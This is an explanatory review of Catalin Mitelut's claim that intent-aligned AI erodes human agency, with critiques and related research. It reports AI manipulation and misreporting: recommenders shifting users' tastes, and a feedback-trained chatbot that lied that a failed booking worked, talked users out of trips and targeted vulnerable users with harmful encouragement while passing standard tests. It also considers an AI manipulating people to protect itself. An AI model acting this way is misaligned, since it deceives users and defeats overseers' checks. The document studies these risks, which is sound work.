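# The reception of Catalin Mitelut's agency-preservation argument, and related critiques of intent alignment

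## What does Mitelut argue, and what do the simulations show?

Intent alignment is the aim of building AI that tries to do what its human users or operators want. Much AI safety research takes that aim for granted and works on the obstacles to it, such as systems that deceive people, misread instructions or game their training scores. In 2023 Catalin Mitelut of the University of Basel, writing with Ben Smith of the University of Oregon and Peter Vamplew of Federation University Australia, argued in a long preprint with equations and simulations that achieving intent alignment would not be enough. They claimed that an AI that does what people intend will still erode their control over their future, because it can change what they intend. Mitelut summarised the argument on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers post, and a later version appeared at ICML, a large machine learning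 conference, as *Position* (2024).

They expect people to lose agency, which Mitelut defines as having several worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and the means to achieve them. The idea comes from the philosophers Amartya Sen and Philip Pettit, and it requires that nobody dominates the person and that the person has the means to act. A person loses agency when there are fewer worthwhile goals they can choose and achieve. Mitelut worries that this could happen to people even while they get everything they ask for.

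### From intention to control

In *Position*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew open by quoting well-known writers on AI safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants systems that "gradually align themselves to user preferences and intentions". Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, sees the danger in systems that "violate human intent in order to increase reward". Both judge the machine by human intention, and Mitelut objects to where that standard comes from.

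The LessWrong summary makes the point with two causal diagrams. In the usual one, human judgement has arrows going out of it and none coming in. Mitelut's version adds arrows into it from biology, society and the AI's own output, which creates a feedback loop. An earlier post, *Agency engineering*, also starts from the premise that outside forces shape what people want. It argues that nobody knows how far consciousness, culture and biology do this, and that the most powerful tools people can build will be tools for predicting human behaviour. It concludes that even aligned AI could weaken people. On its own, the claim that intentions have outside causes is hard to dispute, since advertising relies on influencing what people want.

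Suppose an AI is scored on people's approval, and people bring it a problem that is too hard to solve as they have posed it. The AI can raise its score either by getting closer to a solution or by changing what the people want until something easier satisfies them. For example, someone might ask an assistant for a job that pays well, leaves the evenings free and is close to family, when no such job exists. If the assistant gently played down the importance of free evenings over a few months, the person would end up content with a job that takes them up. This is a preference shift, meaning a change in what a person wants that is caused by an AI system's actions, whether or not anyone built the system to cause it.

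Mitelut and colleagues trace this to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target; here, the measure is approval. They argue that under enough pressure, loss of human control becomes the best available solution and comes about "by design rather than by accident". The summary also describes a slower version of this loss. People have many objectives, and an AI that serves all of them has to make trade-offs along a Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no objective can improve without another getting worse. Mitelut expects the AI to keep shifting weight toward the objectives that are easiest to satisfy, so that the harder ones shrink and eventually drop out of the person's life.

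This step requires that the AI can act in ways that change people's intentions, and that its objective rewards approval given after the change. An AI that judged its results by what the person wanted at the outset would gain nothing by changing those intentions. Readers on LessWrong made a related reply, that a properly aligned AI would refuse to manipulate anyone. Even if both conditions hold, an optimiser will solve the real problem when that is easier than changing the person. So the argument gives good reason to expect trouble where problems are hard and people are easy to influence. It doesn't support the summary's much stronger claim that AI systems are "guaranteed" to reduce human agency. The abstract of *Position* makes a weaker claim, proposing only that agency "may be a more robust standard".

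Mitelut thinks people mostly wouldn't notice that they were losing control and object, because the sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of one's actions and choices, differs from having control. On this account, evolution gave people the feeling as a stand-in for control, and it worked well enough for most of history because what people intended stayed close to what was good for them. Nothing in biology ensures that the feeling fades when real control does, so someone could lose options through hundreds of small interactions with an AI and feel as free as ever.

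The evidence for this comes from psychology and neuroscience, and it is uneven. It is solid on the point that the feeling of agency can be separated from its causes. Mitelut also cites work suggesting that researchers can decode some decisions from neural activity, perhaps before the person is aware of having decided, and argues that anyone whose choices are predictable has less power over their world. From the 1950s to the 2010s, the number of single neurons that scientists could record at once doubled about every 7.4 years, and in 2021 Demas and colleagues recorded a million in mice, at roughly two samples a second. Extrapolating from this progress, Mitelut guesses that decoding human action might take 1% of the neurons in the cortex or fewer, and that the technology could be only years away. One per cent of a human cortex is still around 160 million neurons, so recording that many would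 require a large increase in scale and a move from mice to humans.

Predicting a choice is not the same as controlling it. A friend who can always guess what someone will order has no power over the order. Prediction becomes dangerous when the predictor can also act on it, for instance by arranging the menu, and the decoding studies don't test that. The evidence does support the modest premise that feeling in control is weak proof of being in control, so an absence of complaints shouldn't reassure anyone very much.

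Mitelut concludes that if people can't reliably detect agency loss, their approval can't protect them against it, so somebody has to score agency separately from reward. On this view, if the AI only learned that people value their agency and added this to everything else they value, it could still trade some of that agency for other things. Mitelut also wants AI systems, rather than humans, to do more and more of the scoring, with as little live human feedback as possible. This is an odd conclusion for a defence of human control. It follows from the premise about feelings, but it makes the protection of agency depend entirely on the AI's own evaluation, and people would no longer be trying to catch errors in that evaluation.

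In Mitelut's argument, a person's range of goals narrows even if the AI gains no power and remains an obedient adviser with no plans of its own. The familiar worry about power-seeking is instead that a system will gather money, computers and influence because those help with almost any goal, and that people will lose control as it does. A safety test that looked for AI systems acquiring resources would therefore miss the problem Mitelut describes. Mitelut is even fairly relaxed about power-seeking, which the summary describes as potentially useful for solving tasks and undesirable only when it leads to human harm.

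### The formal definition

The preprint turns the proposal into a formula. It treats the situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the world is in some state, an agent acts, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The person has a set of goals g₁ to gₖ, limited to goals that serve well-being. A function f gives the contribution of each goal to the person's agency at time t, and total agency F is the sum:

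Fₜ = Σᵢ f(gᵢ, t)

To judge an action a, the AI looks one step ahead and adds up the contributions again, this time multiplying each one by a factor U:

K′(Fₜ, a) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(a) · f(gᵢ, t+1)

U equals 1 if the goal contributes at least as much after the action as before. If the contribution has fallen, U equals a penalty factor ζᵢ, which the designer chooses. Mitelut allows any value for it, down to minus infinity for a designer who will accept no loss of options at all. A wider version, K_w, sums over every person whom the action affects. The safe AI then chooses its action by adding two terms:

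E(H(a), I) + K_w(Fₜ, a)

The first is the expected human evaluation H of the action, given the human intent I. The second is the agency score. (The LessWrong summary writes "argmin" in front of this, an instruction to pick the lowest total. That would select the action that scores worst on the two terms together, so Mitelut must mean the highest total.)

The formula has a worse problem than the sign. It penalizes a slight loss more than a total loss, because the penalty factor multiplies what is left of the goal when it should multiply what has been lost. In an example that isn't Mitelut's, one goal contributes 1 before the action and the penalty factor is −10. If the contribution falls to 0.9, the formula gives −10 × 0.9 = −9. If the goal disappears, it gives −10 × 0 = 0.

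The repair is easy. Keep the goal's new contribution and subtract a penalty in proportion to the size of the drop:

f(gᵢ, t+1) − λ · max(0, f(gᵢ, t) − f(gᵢ, t+1))

With λ set to 10, the two rules compare like this for a goal that starts at 1:

| Contribution after the action | Preprint's formula, ζ = −10 | Penalty on the size of the drop, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −5 | −4.5 |
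| 0.1 | −1 | −8.9 |
| 0 | 0 | −10 |

An AI that followed the middle column would have a reason to delete goals entirely. Reducing a goal from 1 to 0 in ten equal steps would incur a total penalty of 45 points, while deleting it in one step would incur none. The strict setting, which was supposed to forbid every loss, also fails for complete losses, because minus infinity times zero is undefined. A factor between 0 and 1 puts the outcomes in the right order, but losing a goal can then never lower the score by more than the goal was contributing, and a decent gain elsewhere will outweigh the loss.

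This flaw is in the 2023 formula, not in the idea behind it. *Position* also offers a formal definition based on "forward-looking explicit agency evaluations", and a penalty on the size of the drop would fit that description.

Other problems remain after the repair. Mitelut calls agency a separate objective that doesn't compete with reward, yet the final rule adds the two together, so with any finite penalty a large enough reward will outweigh a loss of agency. To keep them separate, the rule would have to first exclude actions that reduce agency, then choose among the rest by reward. But training as a surgeon more or less closes off a career as a concert pianist, and when one applicant gets a job the others lose a chance at it. An AI that could never let anyone's chance of reaching any goal decline could help hardly anyone do anything. Somebody has to decide which losses matter. That decision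 is part of f, which the preprint leaves open, and Mitelut acknowledges that computing it is challenging.

Mitelut calls the research meant to fill that gap "agency foundations". Its central question is how even a well-meaning and perfectly trained AI should represent human well-being and agency. One starting point is work by Franzmeyer and colleagues in 2021, who trained "altruistic" agents to help another agent, without knowing its goals, by widening the range of states it could reach.

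### The simulations

The preprint also tries to show agency loss in a toy world. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four actions, which give rewards with different probabilities but the same long-run average. For example, if one action always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 100 once in a hundred tries, both give 1 per try on average, so neither is the better choice on average. An AI watches and learns by temporal-difference learning, keeping a running estimate of each action's value and adjusting it slightly after each reward.

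An observer with perfect knowledge would value all four actions equally, but one that learns from rewards can come to prefer some of them through sampling noise. For example, its estimate of the action that occasionally yields 100 falls during a long run of zeros, jumps when the 100 arrives, and then falls again. So an AI can favour some options for reasons unrelated to their value, and a person who took its advice would never find out, because following it yields as much on average as ignoring it. That possibility is hard to reconcile with the summary's description of the simulated AI systems as having a "perfect representation of human values", since an AI with such a representation would have seen four equal options.

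The actions' values start equal, but each drifts at random, and the AI also nudges the value of the action it recommends by 0.005 times the size of the random drift. After 10,000 steps, one action dominates, and the person chooses it nearly every time. The summary reports the same pattern averaged over 100 runs, with most of the reward coming from a single action.

A small, steady push can matter because its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random steps mostly cancel out and their typical total grows only with the square root of that number. If a typical random step is one unit and the push is 0.005 units per step, then after 100 steps random drift has typically moved a value about 10 units and the push has added half a unit, which nobody would notice. After a million steps, drift has typically moved the value about 1,000 units and the push has added 5,000. Any steady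 push eventually exceeds random drift, however weak it is. This is the best result in the simulations, because a bias too small to detect in a single conversation is what one would expect from an assistant that people consult all day for years.

By step 10,000, though, the push is smaller than the drift. If the drift is an ordinary random walk, it has moved each value about 100 units by then, while the push has added at most 50. The two don't become equal until step 40,000. Something else must be contributing, probably the feedback loop in which the AI recommends whichever action is ahead and so strengthens leads that arose by chance. But four values that drift independently will spread apart even without an AI, and a person who usually picks the highest will settle on it. Comparison with an AI-free run is therefore very important. The summary reports that total reward is much larger with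 the AI than without it, but its figure omits the AI-free run, and total reward doesn't measure whether the person has fewer choices.

The simulations show what follows if AI advice changes what things are worth to people. They can't show whether it does, or how strongly, because Mitelut wrote that effect into the code. Answering those questions would require experiments on people, and the closest existing evidence comes from research on recommender systems.

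The other limit is that the simulation records which actions the person chooses, while Mitelut defined agency by which goals remain open. At step 10,000 the person could still pick any of the four actions. Similarly, somebody who eats at the same restaurant every night because it keeps improving has narrow habits but could still eat elsewhere. If an action's value stands in for f, its contribution to agency, then by the preprint's own formula the AI has added to the person's agency, because its nudge raises one value and lowers none. The simulated person is also earning more than before.

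Unused options might not stay open. Restaurants without customers close, and people forget skills they no longer use. If unused options disappear, then narrow choices today lead to a real loss of agency later, and Mitelut's conclusion is much more plausible. The summary includes a sketch of something like this, in which an AI looks after a mouse on a small grid with squares for food, social contact, danger and the unknown. The AI removes the dangerous square, then others, until the mouse has the minimum it needs to survive. This sketch illustrates the hypothesis but doesn't test it. The four-action simulation has no mechanism that makes unused options disappear, and adding one would have made it a much better test.

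Mitelut also tried to fix this by freezing the AI's estimate of the person's values at the start, so that it couldn't pursue values it had itself changed. The LessWrong summary reports similar results, with a single action again coming to dominate. This isn't surprising, because the AI still influences the person. Freezing stops it from switching its support to whichever action is ahead, but an AI that never revises which action it favours pushes in the same direction at every step. A frozen estimate is also a weaker safeguard than an objective that penalises the AI for changing the person, and neither of these two runs includes such a penalty.

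## How did LessWrong readers and alignment researchers respond?

The LessWrong readers who replied to Mitelut argued with his premises rather than his formula or simulations. Only about ten readers discussed agency across three threads, one each in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and Mitelut answered most of the objections himself. The discussion was fairly friendly. One commenter on *Agency engineering*, who also works on defining agency and preventing manipulation, called it "interesting and important" that even an aligned agent can undermine human agency.

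The 2023 thread is under the summary of the preprint, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, which was also Mitelut's entry in the AI Worldviews Contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds a lot of AI safety work. The entry addresses the contest's second question, whether humanity is likely to suffer an existential catastrophe if someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Mitelut thinks it is likely, because researchers focus on representing human values accurately and ignore how those values change. In the entry's worst case, people keep only what they need to survive and lose all political, economic and social power. The claim that AI can narrow what people want doesn't establish this, because people with narrow tastes can still vote. The entry doesn't explain how they would lose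 that power, and the comments under the post didn't press Mitelut on it.

### Is agency just one more human value?

One reader of the 2023 summary liked the goal but disputed the method. The reader wrote that people obviously want several good options to choose from, so an AI that learns human values should learn to leave them those options. This is the hope behind value learning, the approach of building AI that infers people's values from evidence such as their behaviour and statements. The reader worried that Mitelut was treating agency as a separate problem, when "preferring agency is a paradigmatic human value" and a general solution ought to cover it.

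Mitelut broadly agreed but gave two reasons for keeping agency separate. The first was that unless agency has priority, optimisation will put "decimating pressure" on truth and other human values. The second was that those values are flexible and have no hard biological limit on how far they can shrink, so they are a poor guide for a system that can predict what people will do next.

The first reason is the weaker one. People give up options all the time, often sensibly. Someone who marries or buys a house gives up a good deal of freedom, and an AI that weighed freedom as that person does would be right to help. Such trades become a problem if the AI misjudges how much the person values freedom, or if it can change how much they value it.

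That possibility is why the second reason is better. Someone who enjoys managing their own savings might hand the job to an AI for a couple of years and no longer care about it by the end. A perfectly accurate value learner would then correctly conclude that control over their savings matters little to them. Accuracy doesn't protect against this, because the AI's own help produced the indifference it then learned.

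The reader could answer that people also have views about how their wants should change. If someone had asked the saver at the start, they might well have objected to losing interest in their goal, and an AI that had learned this would count the change as a harm. Mitelut could fairly reply that those views are malleable too. But a separate agency score has the same problem, because whoever chose the goals it protects would have to draw on human values. So Mitelut's proposal amounts to learning one value early and then protecting it from revision.

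Constitutions do something like this when they stop an ordinary majority from restricting free speech, because people value it and expect to be tempted to trade it away. On that reading, the reader is right that agency is a value, and Mitelut may be right that it needs special protection, but the reply doesn't show that agency is a different kind of problem.

Protecting a value from revision also protects any mistakes in it. *Agency engineering* ends by suggesting that people decide what they value and hard-code it ("Like really hard!"), even if that means sanctions or war against countries that violate the protected rights. Charlie Steiner, a regular on LessWrong, raised a version of this worry in 2022, predicting that more time with the site's archives would leave Mitelut "a lot more pessimistic about hardcoding complicated rules" and more interested in how to learn them correctly. Mitelut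 conceded that hard-wiring was "probably not the best solution", but cited self-determination theory, a body of work in psychology, as evidence that evolution hard-wired the needs for agency and belonging into most complex organisms.

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* returned to the idea the following year. Its research programme includes turning the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into formal rules and looking for AI systems with "hard boundaries of protection around human agency". Human rights are a sensible place to start because courts have spent decades interpreting them, though the fact that this took decades supports Steiner's position.

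### Would a truly aligned AI leave intentions alone?

In the 2022 post, Mitelut claimed that AI aligned to human intent will change what people want "as a feature—not as a failure mode", and expected this to be the post's most controversial claim. A commenter named Nathan replied by distinguishing an almost-aligned AI, which seems safe at first but warps society in bad ways, from a truly aligned AI, which actively protects people from the warping influence of powerful technology.

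Nathan then read Mitelut as making two claims. The first is that people might mistake an almost-aligned AI for a truly aligned one and let it reshape their culture and thinking before they noticed anything wrong. By then it could be very hard to stop, because the AI could use the same manipulation to protect itself. The second is that people are likely to make this mistake, because true alignment is very hard to achieve and to distinguish from near-alignment. Nathan agreed that the mistake would be dangerous but wasn't sure it was likely. Nathan also suggested that an AI could fall short of true alignment by being too easy to misuse, since an unscrupulous person could use it against the public to gain power.

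This distinction settles the question by definition. If "truly aligned" includes protecting people from being warped, then no truly aligned AI will warp them, and the difficulty becomes building and recognising such an AI. Mitelut raised a deeper objection, that society creates people's intentions, probably more than biology does, and that nobody understands the process well enough to specify how an intention forms or what would count as interfering with it. Mitelut's most hopeful reading of "truly aligned" was an AI that solved the problem of free will and then worked with humanity to redesign its goals, which Mitelut called a very tall order.

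This answer to Nathan would also undermine Mitelut's argument. Nobody has ever had an uninfluenced intention, so if people need one as a baseline before they can call anything manipulation, Mitelut can't say that AI warps intentions either. In practice, people identify manipulation without that baseline. A court can throw out a contract that someone signed under threat without working out what they would have wanted if they had grown up without parents, schools or advertising. An AI could follow rules against threats, lies and exploiting panic in much the same way.

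Mitelut's reply is much stronger against influence that doesn't involve manipulation. The post mentions research on group identity which found that progressives tend to support a conservative policy when they learn that their side voted for it, and that conservatives do the same with progressive policies. If millions of people asked an assistant how their party voted, its truthful answers would change many opinions without manipulating anyone. Nathan's truly aligned AI would have to decide whether to protect people from this influence, and a ban on manipulation wouldn't help it decide.

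The result is also hard to judge. In another of the post's examples, people ask an AGI to solve cancer, and along the way it shifts what they will accept as a solution, perhaps to include extremely precise monitoring of their lives. If they approve afterwards, it may be because the solution is good or because the AI changed their moral standards. Writing down the standards beforehand would help, but a rule that ignored every later change of mind would also exclude changes made for good reasons, such as learning that the monitoring is less intrusive than they feared. Nobody in the thread offered a test for telling these cases apart, so at least this part of Mitelut's point stands.

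Another reader, commenting in 2023, extended the question to cities, capitalism, religion, mass media and electoral democracy, all of which deplete human agency compared with some alternatives. The reader also used ChatGPT to compile a list of philosophers who had similar worries about technology, including Jacques Ellul, who described technology as an autonomous force that erodes individual freedom, and Herbert Marcuse, who thought advanced industrial society used technology to limit dissent. The comment was sympathetic, but it makes Mitelut's case harder to assess. If existing institutions already deplete agency, Mitelut needs to show whether AI increases or reduces that loss, and by how much. An assistant that helps someone fight a bureaucracy, for example, might well increase their agency.

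### Seth Herd's instruction-following AI

The 2024 discussion was mostly about whether to stop AI safety research, but a small part concerned agency. There, Mitelut repeated the claim that an AI under enough pressure to solve a problem that is too hard will change what the person wants. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, replied that any working form of intent alignment has to stop the AI from changing people's intent "on purpose", and that this problem is solvable with an AGI that understands the concept.

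Mitelut answered that intent and goal formation are among "the most complex notions in the universe" because they involve genetics, development, psychology and culture. Humanity has a good list of things not to do, in documents like the UN declaration, but a much vaguer idea of what a good long-term outcome looks like.

This didn't meet the objection, as Herd pointed out. Herd had meant that the AI must understand manipulation well enough to avoid it, which is a smaller task than understanding where intentions come from. Herd agreed that a person's "true" intent is very hard to determine, especially far into the future, and called that a huge problem for coherent extrapolated volition. Under that proposal, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2004, AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Under Herd's alternative, "do what I mean and check", the AI just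 tries to do what a particular person tells it to. That person decides what they intend, and the AI only has to work out what they meant and ask when it isn't sure.

Herd's reply is the most damaging to Mitelut's argument, because an AI that aims to follow the instruction rather than win approval has no incentive to change people. Mitelut's fallback, a list of things not to do, also supports Herd, because it is roughly what an AI needs to avoid manipulating people.

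But whether Herd's proposal avoids Mitelut's problem depends on the AI's exact goal. Suppose someone tells it to find a cure for their illness and it can't. An AI that aims to carry out that instruction as given will keep looking or report failure. One that aims to have no unfulfilled instructions has a reason to persuade the person to ask for something easier, which is the problem Mitelut describes. Herd's proposal needs the first kind of AI, but training on people's satisfaction could easily produce the second.

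Checking doesn't catch every case either. A novelist might ask an assistant to tighten a chapter, then to draft a scene, then to draft most of the book. The assistant checks each time, and the novelist sincerely says yes. A check compares the AI's understanding with what the person wants now, so it will pass however much their wants have changed. Herd's "on purpose" doesn't cover this kind of gradual change. Whether the change is a loss of agency depends on whether the novelist can still write a book alone.

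How well an AI must understand manipulation is also unsettled. Most adults can recognise an obvious case, and that level of understanding may be enough for everyday requests. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a later post, calls for a definition robust enough to survive specification gaming, where a system satisfies the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose, and ontological crises, where a system's picture of the world changes so much that its old concepts no longer fit anything. Its author was still looking for one. Herd may be right that the problem is solvable, but it isn't yet solved to the standard needed for a very capable optimiser.

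### Prediction and free will

*Agency engineering* opens by saying that humanity hasn't solved "the free will problem", and several readers didn't know what Mitelut meant. One asked whether bacteria, fish, cats or people with brain trauma have free will. Mitelut apologised for the confusion, added a note to the post, and explained that even experts disagree. About 60% of professional philosophers are compatibilists, who think people can be free even if prior causes determine everything they do.

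A commenter called TAG then separated two questions that the post had conflated: whether free will exists, and how powerful AI might affect the agency people have in practice, which could matter a great deal even if it falls short of free will in the traditional sense. TAG also denied that prediction bears on the first question, arguing that a perfect predictor is possible only in a deterministic universe, where determinism itself threatens freedom. "You don't become unfree when someone predicts you," TAG wrote, because in such a universe you were already unfree. TAG added that a powerful AI could manipulate people in many ways besides prediction.

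TAG is right, and the example that opens Mitelut's post supports TAG's view. Mitelut recalls that Thomas Aquinas asked whether people can be free when God knows everything they will do. Aquinas answered yes, and Mitelut attributes this mostly to Aquinas's God not being interested in interfering. By that reasoning, the danger is interference, yet in the 2023 summary Mitelut still counts being predictable as a loss of power in itself.

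One version of the claim works. In a negotiation, a seller who can predict the highest price a buyer will pay can charge exactly that, and the buyer loses all the benefit of bargaining even though no one has changed their preferences. The prediction needn't be perfect, so the argument doesn't depend on determinism. It does require a predictor that has opposing interests and acts on its predictions, which describes a company's sales software better than an obedient assistant.

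Mitelut did fix the other half of the complaint. The 2023 definition of agency is based on goals and means, and doesn't depend on whether anyone has free will. It answers TAG's practical question without addressing the theoretical one.

### What is new in the proposed research

Thomas Kwa objected that the research Mitelut proposes falls within ordinary AI safety work. This seems fair for much of it. Studying how AI systems represent people's agency applies interpretability research, which tries to understand what happens inside a model, to a new target. Mitelut also notes that researchers were already formalising harmful behaviours such as deception.

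In "benevolent games", a more distinctive proposal, Mitelut would assume a nearly omnipotent AI that is completely truthful, understands human values perfectly and has no instrumental goals (goals it pursues only as a means to others), and then ask how it could deal with people safely. Most safety researchers are trying to reach that starting point. The oddest proposal is to train models on biometric and neural data to find out how well they can predict behaviour, since this would develop the ability Mitelut fears. Mitelut argues that somebody will certainly train on such data anyway, so it is better to know the limits early.

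The authors also concede large limitations. The calculation may be intractable, it would be costly, and the proposal doesn't solve intent alignment itself. The first two are easy to believe, because under the wider version of the formula, an action that affects a million people with ten goals each needs ten million estimates about the future.

The third concession makes agency preservation an addition to the usual programme, which is closer to what Kwa was saying. Mitelut presents it as an alternative that challenges intent alignment, but an AI that ignored its designers' intentions would ignore their agency score too, so the designers would first need to solve a good part of intent alignment.

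### From preprint to conference paper

ICML accepted the work in 2024 as a position paper, a type of paper that argues for a view and doesn't have to report new results. Acceptance means that reviewers found the argument worth putting before the field, which is weaker than an endorsement of its conclusion. The authors also changed the abstract between the preprint and *Position*:

| Subject | 2023 preprint | *Position* (2024) |
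|---|---|---|
| Separating agency from other objectives | It "needs to be separated explicitly and a priori" | It "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for" |
| Systems that fall short | AI aligned to human intent | "Truthful AIs aligned solely to human intent" |
| Formal definition | "The first formal definition" | "A formal definition" |
| Who evaluates agency | Increasingly AI systems, "not humans" | Not mentioned |
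| Simulations | Offered as showing how agency loss can occur | Not mentioned |

Most of the changes make the abstract more cautious, though the title still says "must". Adding "truthful" makes it less cautious, because it implies that honesty isn't enough to make an intent-aligned system safe. The change from "needs" to "may need" matters most for the dispute over value learning. The reader who objected in 2023 thought a general solution to learning human values would also protect agency, while Mitelut thought agency had to be removed from the optimisation first. If removing it only may be necessary, they disagree about how likely value learning is to fail, and experiments could help settle that.

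## How does the argument compare with work on preference manipulation and assistance games?

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online, are a natural place to look for preference shift outside Mitelut's simulations. The same people use them every day, and operators score the systems on clicks and viewing time, which are a rough measure of approval.

Stuart Russell made the basic argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that a system built to maximise clicks will learn to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", and added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

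The incentive to manipulate preferences depends on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose a site has a thousand videos about football and ten about beekeeping. A recommender that maximizes only the next click will show a beekeeper the bee videos. One that maximizes clicks over the next year does better by giving up a few now to get the beekeeper interested in football, even if nobody programmed it to do so.

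### What recommenders do to their users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this on simulated users. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and users engage more with items closer to that direction. Users start near 130 degrees and drift toward tastes they expect the recommender to serve well. In some parts of the circle, they also choose less randomly, which makes them easier to please.

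The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-run engagement. The long-run system shifted users' tastes away from where they started and into one small region. The short-term system did the same, but much less.

They also simulated a recommender that shows random items, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender, a kind of comparison that Mitelut's simulations lack. Then they trained systems with a penalty for changing users' tastes. The reward counted engagement, but also how engaging the chosen items would have been under the user's starting tastes and under the tastes that random items would have produced.

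| Recommender | Engagement by current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-run training raised engagement by 31%, but with items that users would originally have found worthless. The penalty fixed this, but it cut engagement by about 30%, to below the short-sighted system's level. The paper calls this drop slight, which is hard to reconcile with its size, and a company that depends on advertising would certainly notice it. The gains in the last two columns are also partly to be expected, because the researchers trained the penalised system on those same measures.

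A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it overrated the manipulative system, estimating a combined score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. The researchers acknowledged that they had designed an environment that would reward manipulation, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens on real platforms.

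There is now some evidence from a real platform. In a 2023 experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinion in a conservative direction. For example, about 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't.

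Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect, probably because it had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off. Switching it on or off didn't change party loyalty. These results are good evidence that a deployed recommender can change what people think and that removing it doesn't undo the change, but they don't show that the change made users any easier for X's algorithm to engage.

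*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) set up test accounts with a mix of neutral and polarising interests and found that TikTok's feed quickly moved toward neutral, safe videos. This doesn't fit the simple claim that recommenders push everyone to extremes. However, this part of the audit used only 32 accounts, and test accounts can't show whether a feed changes people's opinions.

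*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from people's behaviour during the campaign, and their engagement stayed higher afterwards. So the feedback loop Mitelut describes exists, at least in the sense that a brief change in behaviour can last once a recommender learns from it. But the campaign may have revealed interests people already had, in which case the recommender was serving them better. None of these studies shows a recommender shifting preferences because users with the new preferences are easier to please.

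### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment to Mitelut's scenario. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly retrained a chatbot built on a small language model, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to lie that the booking had worked. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. This attempt to change the user's mind is almost exactly what Mitelut predicts, since the chatbot couldn't give the user what they wanted and tried to make them want something else.

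In another setting, the chatbot acts as a therapist for users with problems such as drug abuse. Even when only 2% of users would reward it for encouraging their harmful behavior, it learned to identify those users from their backgrounds and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model.

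Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up 75% of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second model often helped more. In the booking setting, it stopped the lying but left the chatbot steering people away from their trips, which is harder to detect. This supports the claim in *Position* that truthfulness isn't enough.

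The users were simulated, however, and the conversations lasted one or two turns. Attempts to train over as many as ten steps were too unstable to produce more manipulation. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce this strategy, but not whether the strategy changes real people over months. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, finds "meaningful potential" for people to lose power in particular situations. It also calls for research that follows users over many sessions, which a test of Mitelut's slow version would need.

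### Assistance games

Russell's remedy is to change the machine's objective. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share the person's goal, but the machine is uncertain what that goal is and must learn it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) writes the shared reward as R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Here s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the person and the machine, and θ is the person's goal, which only the person knows. The machine assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates those probabilities as it observes the person's actions. For example, it can infer which shape someone is building from how they place blocks.

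Uncertainty about what a person wants gives the machine a reason to ask before acting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it estimates an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person will refuse in the bad cases. The same calculation gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off, as long as they know their own goal and the machine expects them to judge well. Russell contends that uncertainty about human preferences will keep AI systems safe, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020).

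Assistance games also address part of Mitelut's complaint about approval. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which tests the approach on building tasks in Minecraft, notes that the machine's performance depends on the true reward, not on human feedback. The machine would therefore gain nothing by tricking someone into giving it a good rating.

So it is odd that *Position* quotes Russell as a representative of intent alignment. (The LessWrong summary, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, had quoted another safety researcher, Evan Hubinger, in that role.) Russell does want machines to serve human preferences, so the quotation is fair to that extent, but it is unfair if it leads readers to conclude that he overlooked the danger of machines changing those preferences. He warned about this in *Human Compatible*, four years before Mitelut's preprint, and co-authored the 2022 recommender study.

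Russell's treatment of changing preferences is less complete, at least as readers of his book describe it. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?* says Russell asks whether someone who prefers A could ever sensibly choose to start preferring B. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of the last third of the book, reports his answer that the AI's behaviour will change as people's ideas become more enlightened. This answer is reassuring only if the AI did not cause the change in people's ideas.

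### Which preferences count?

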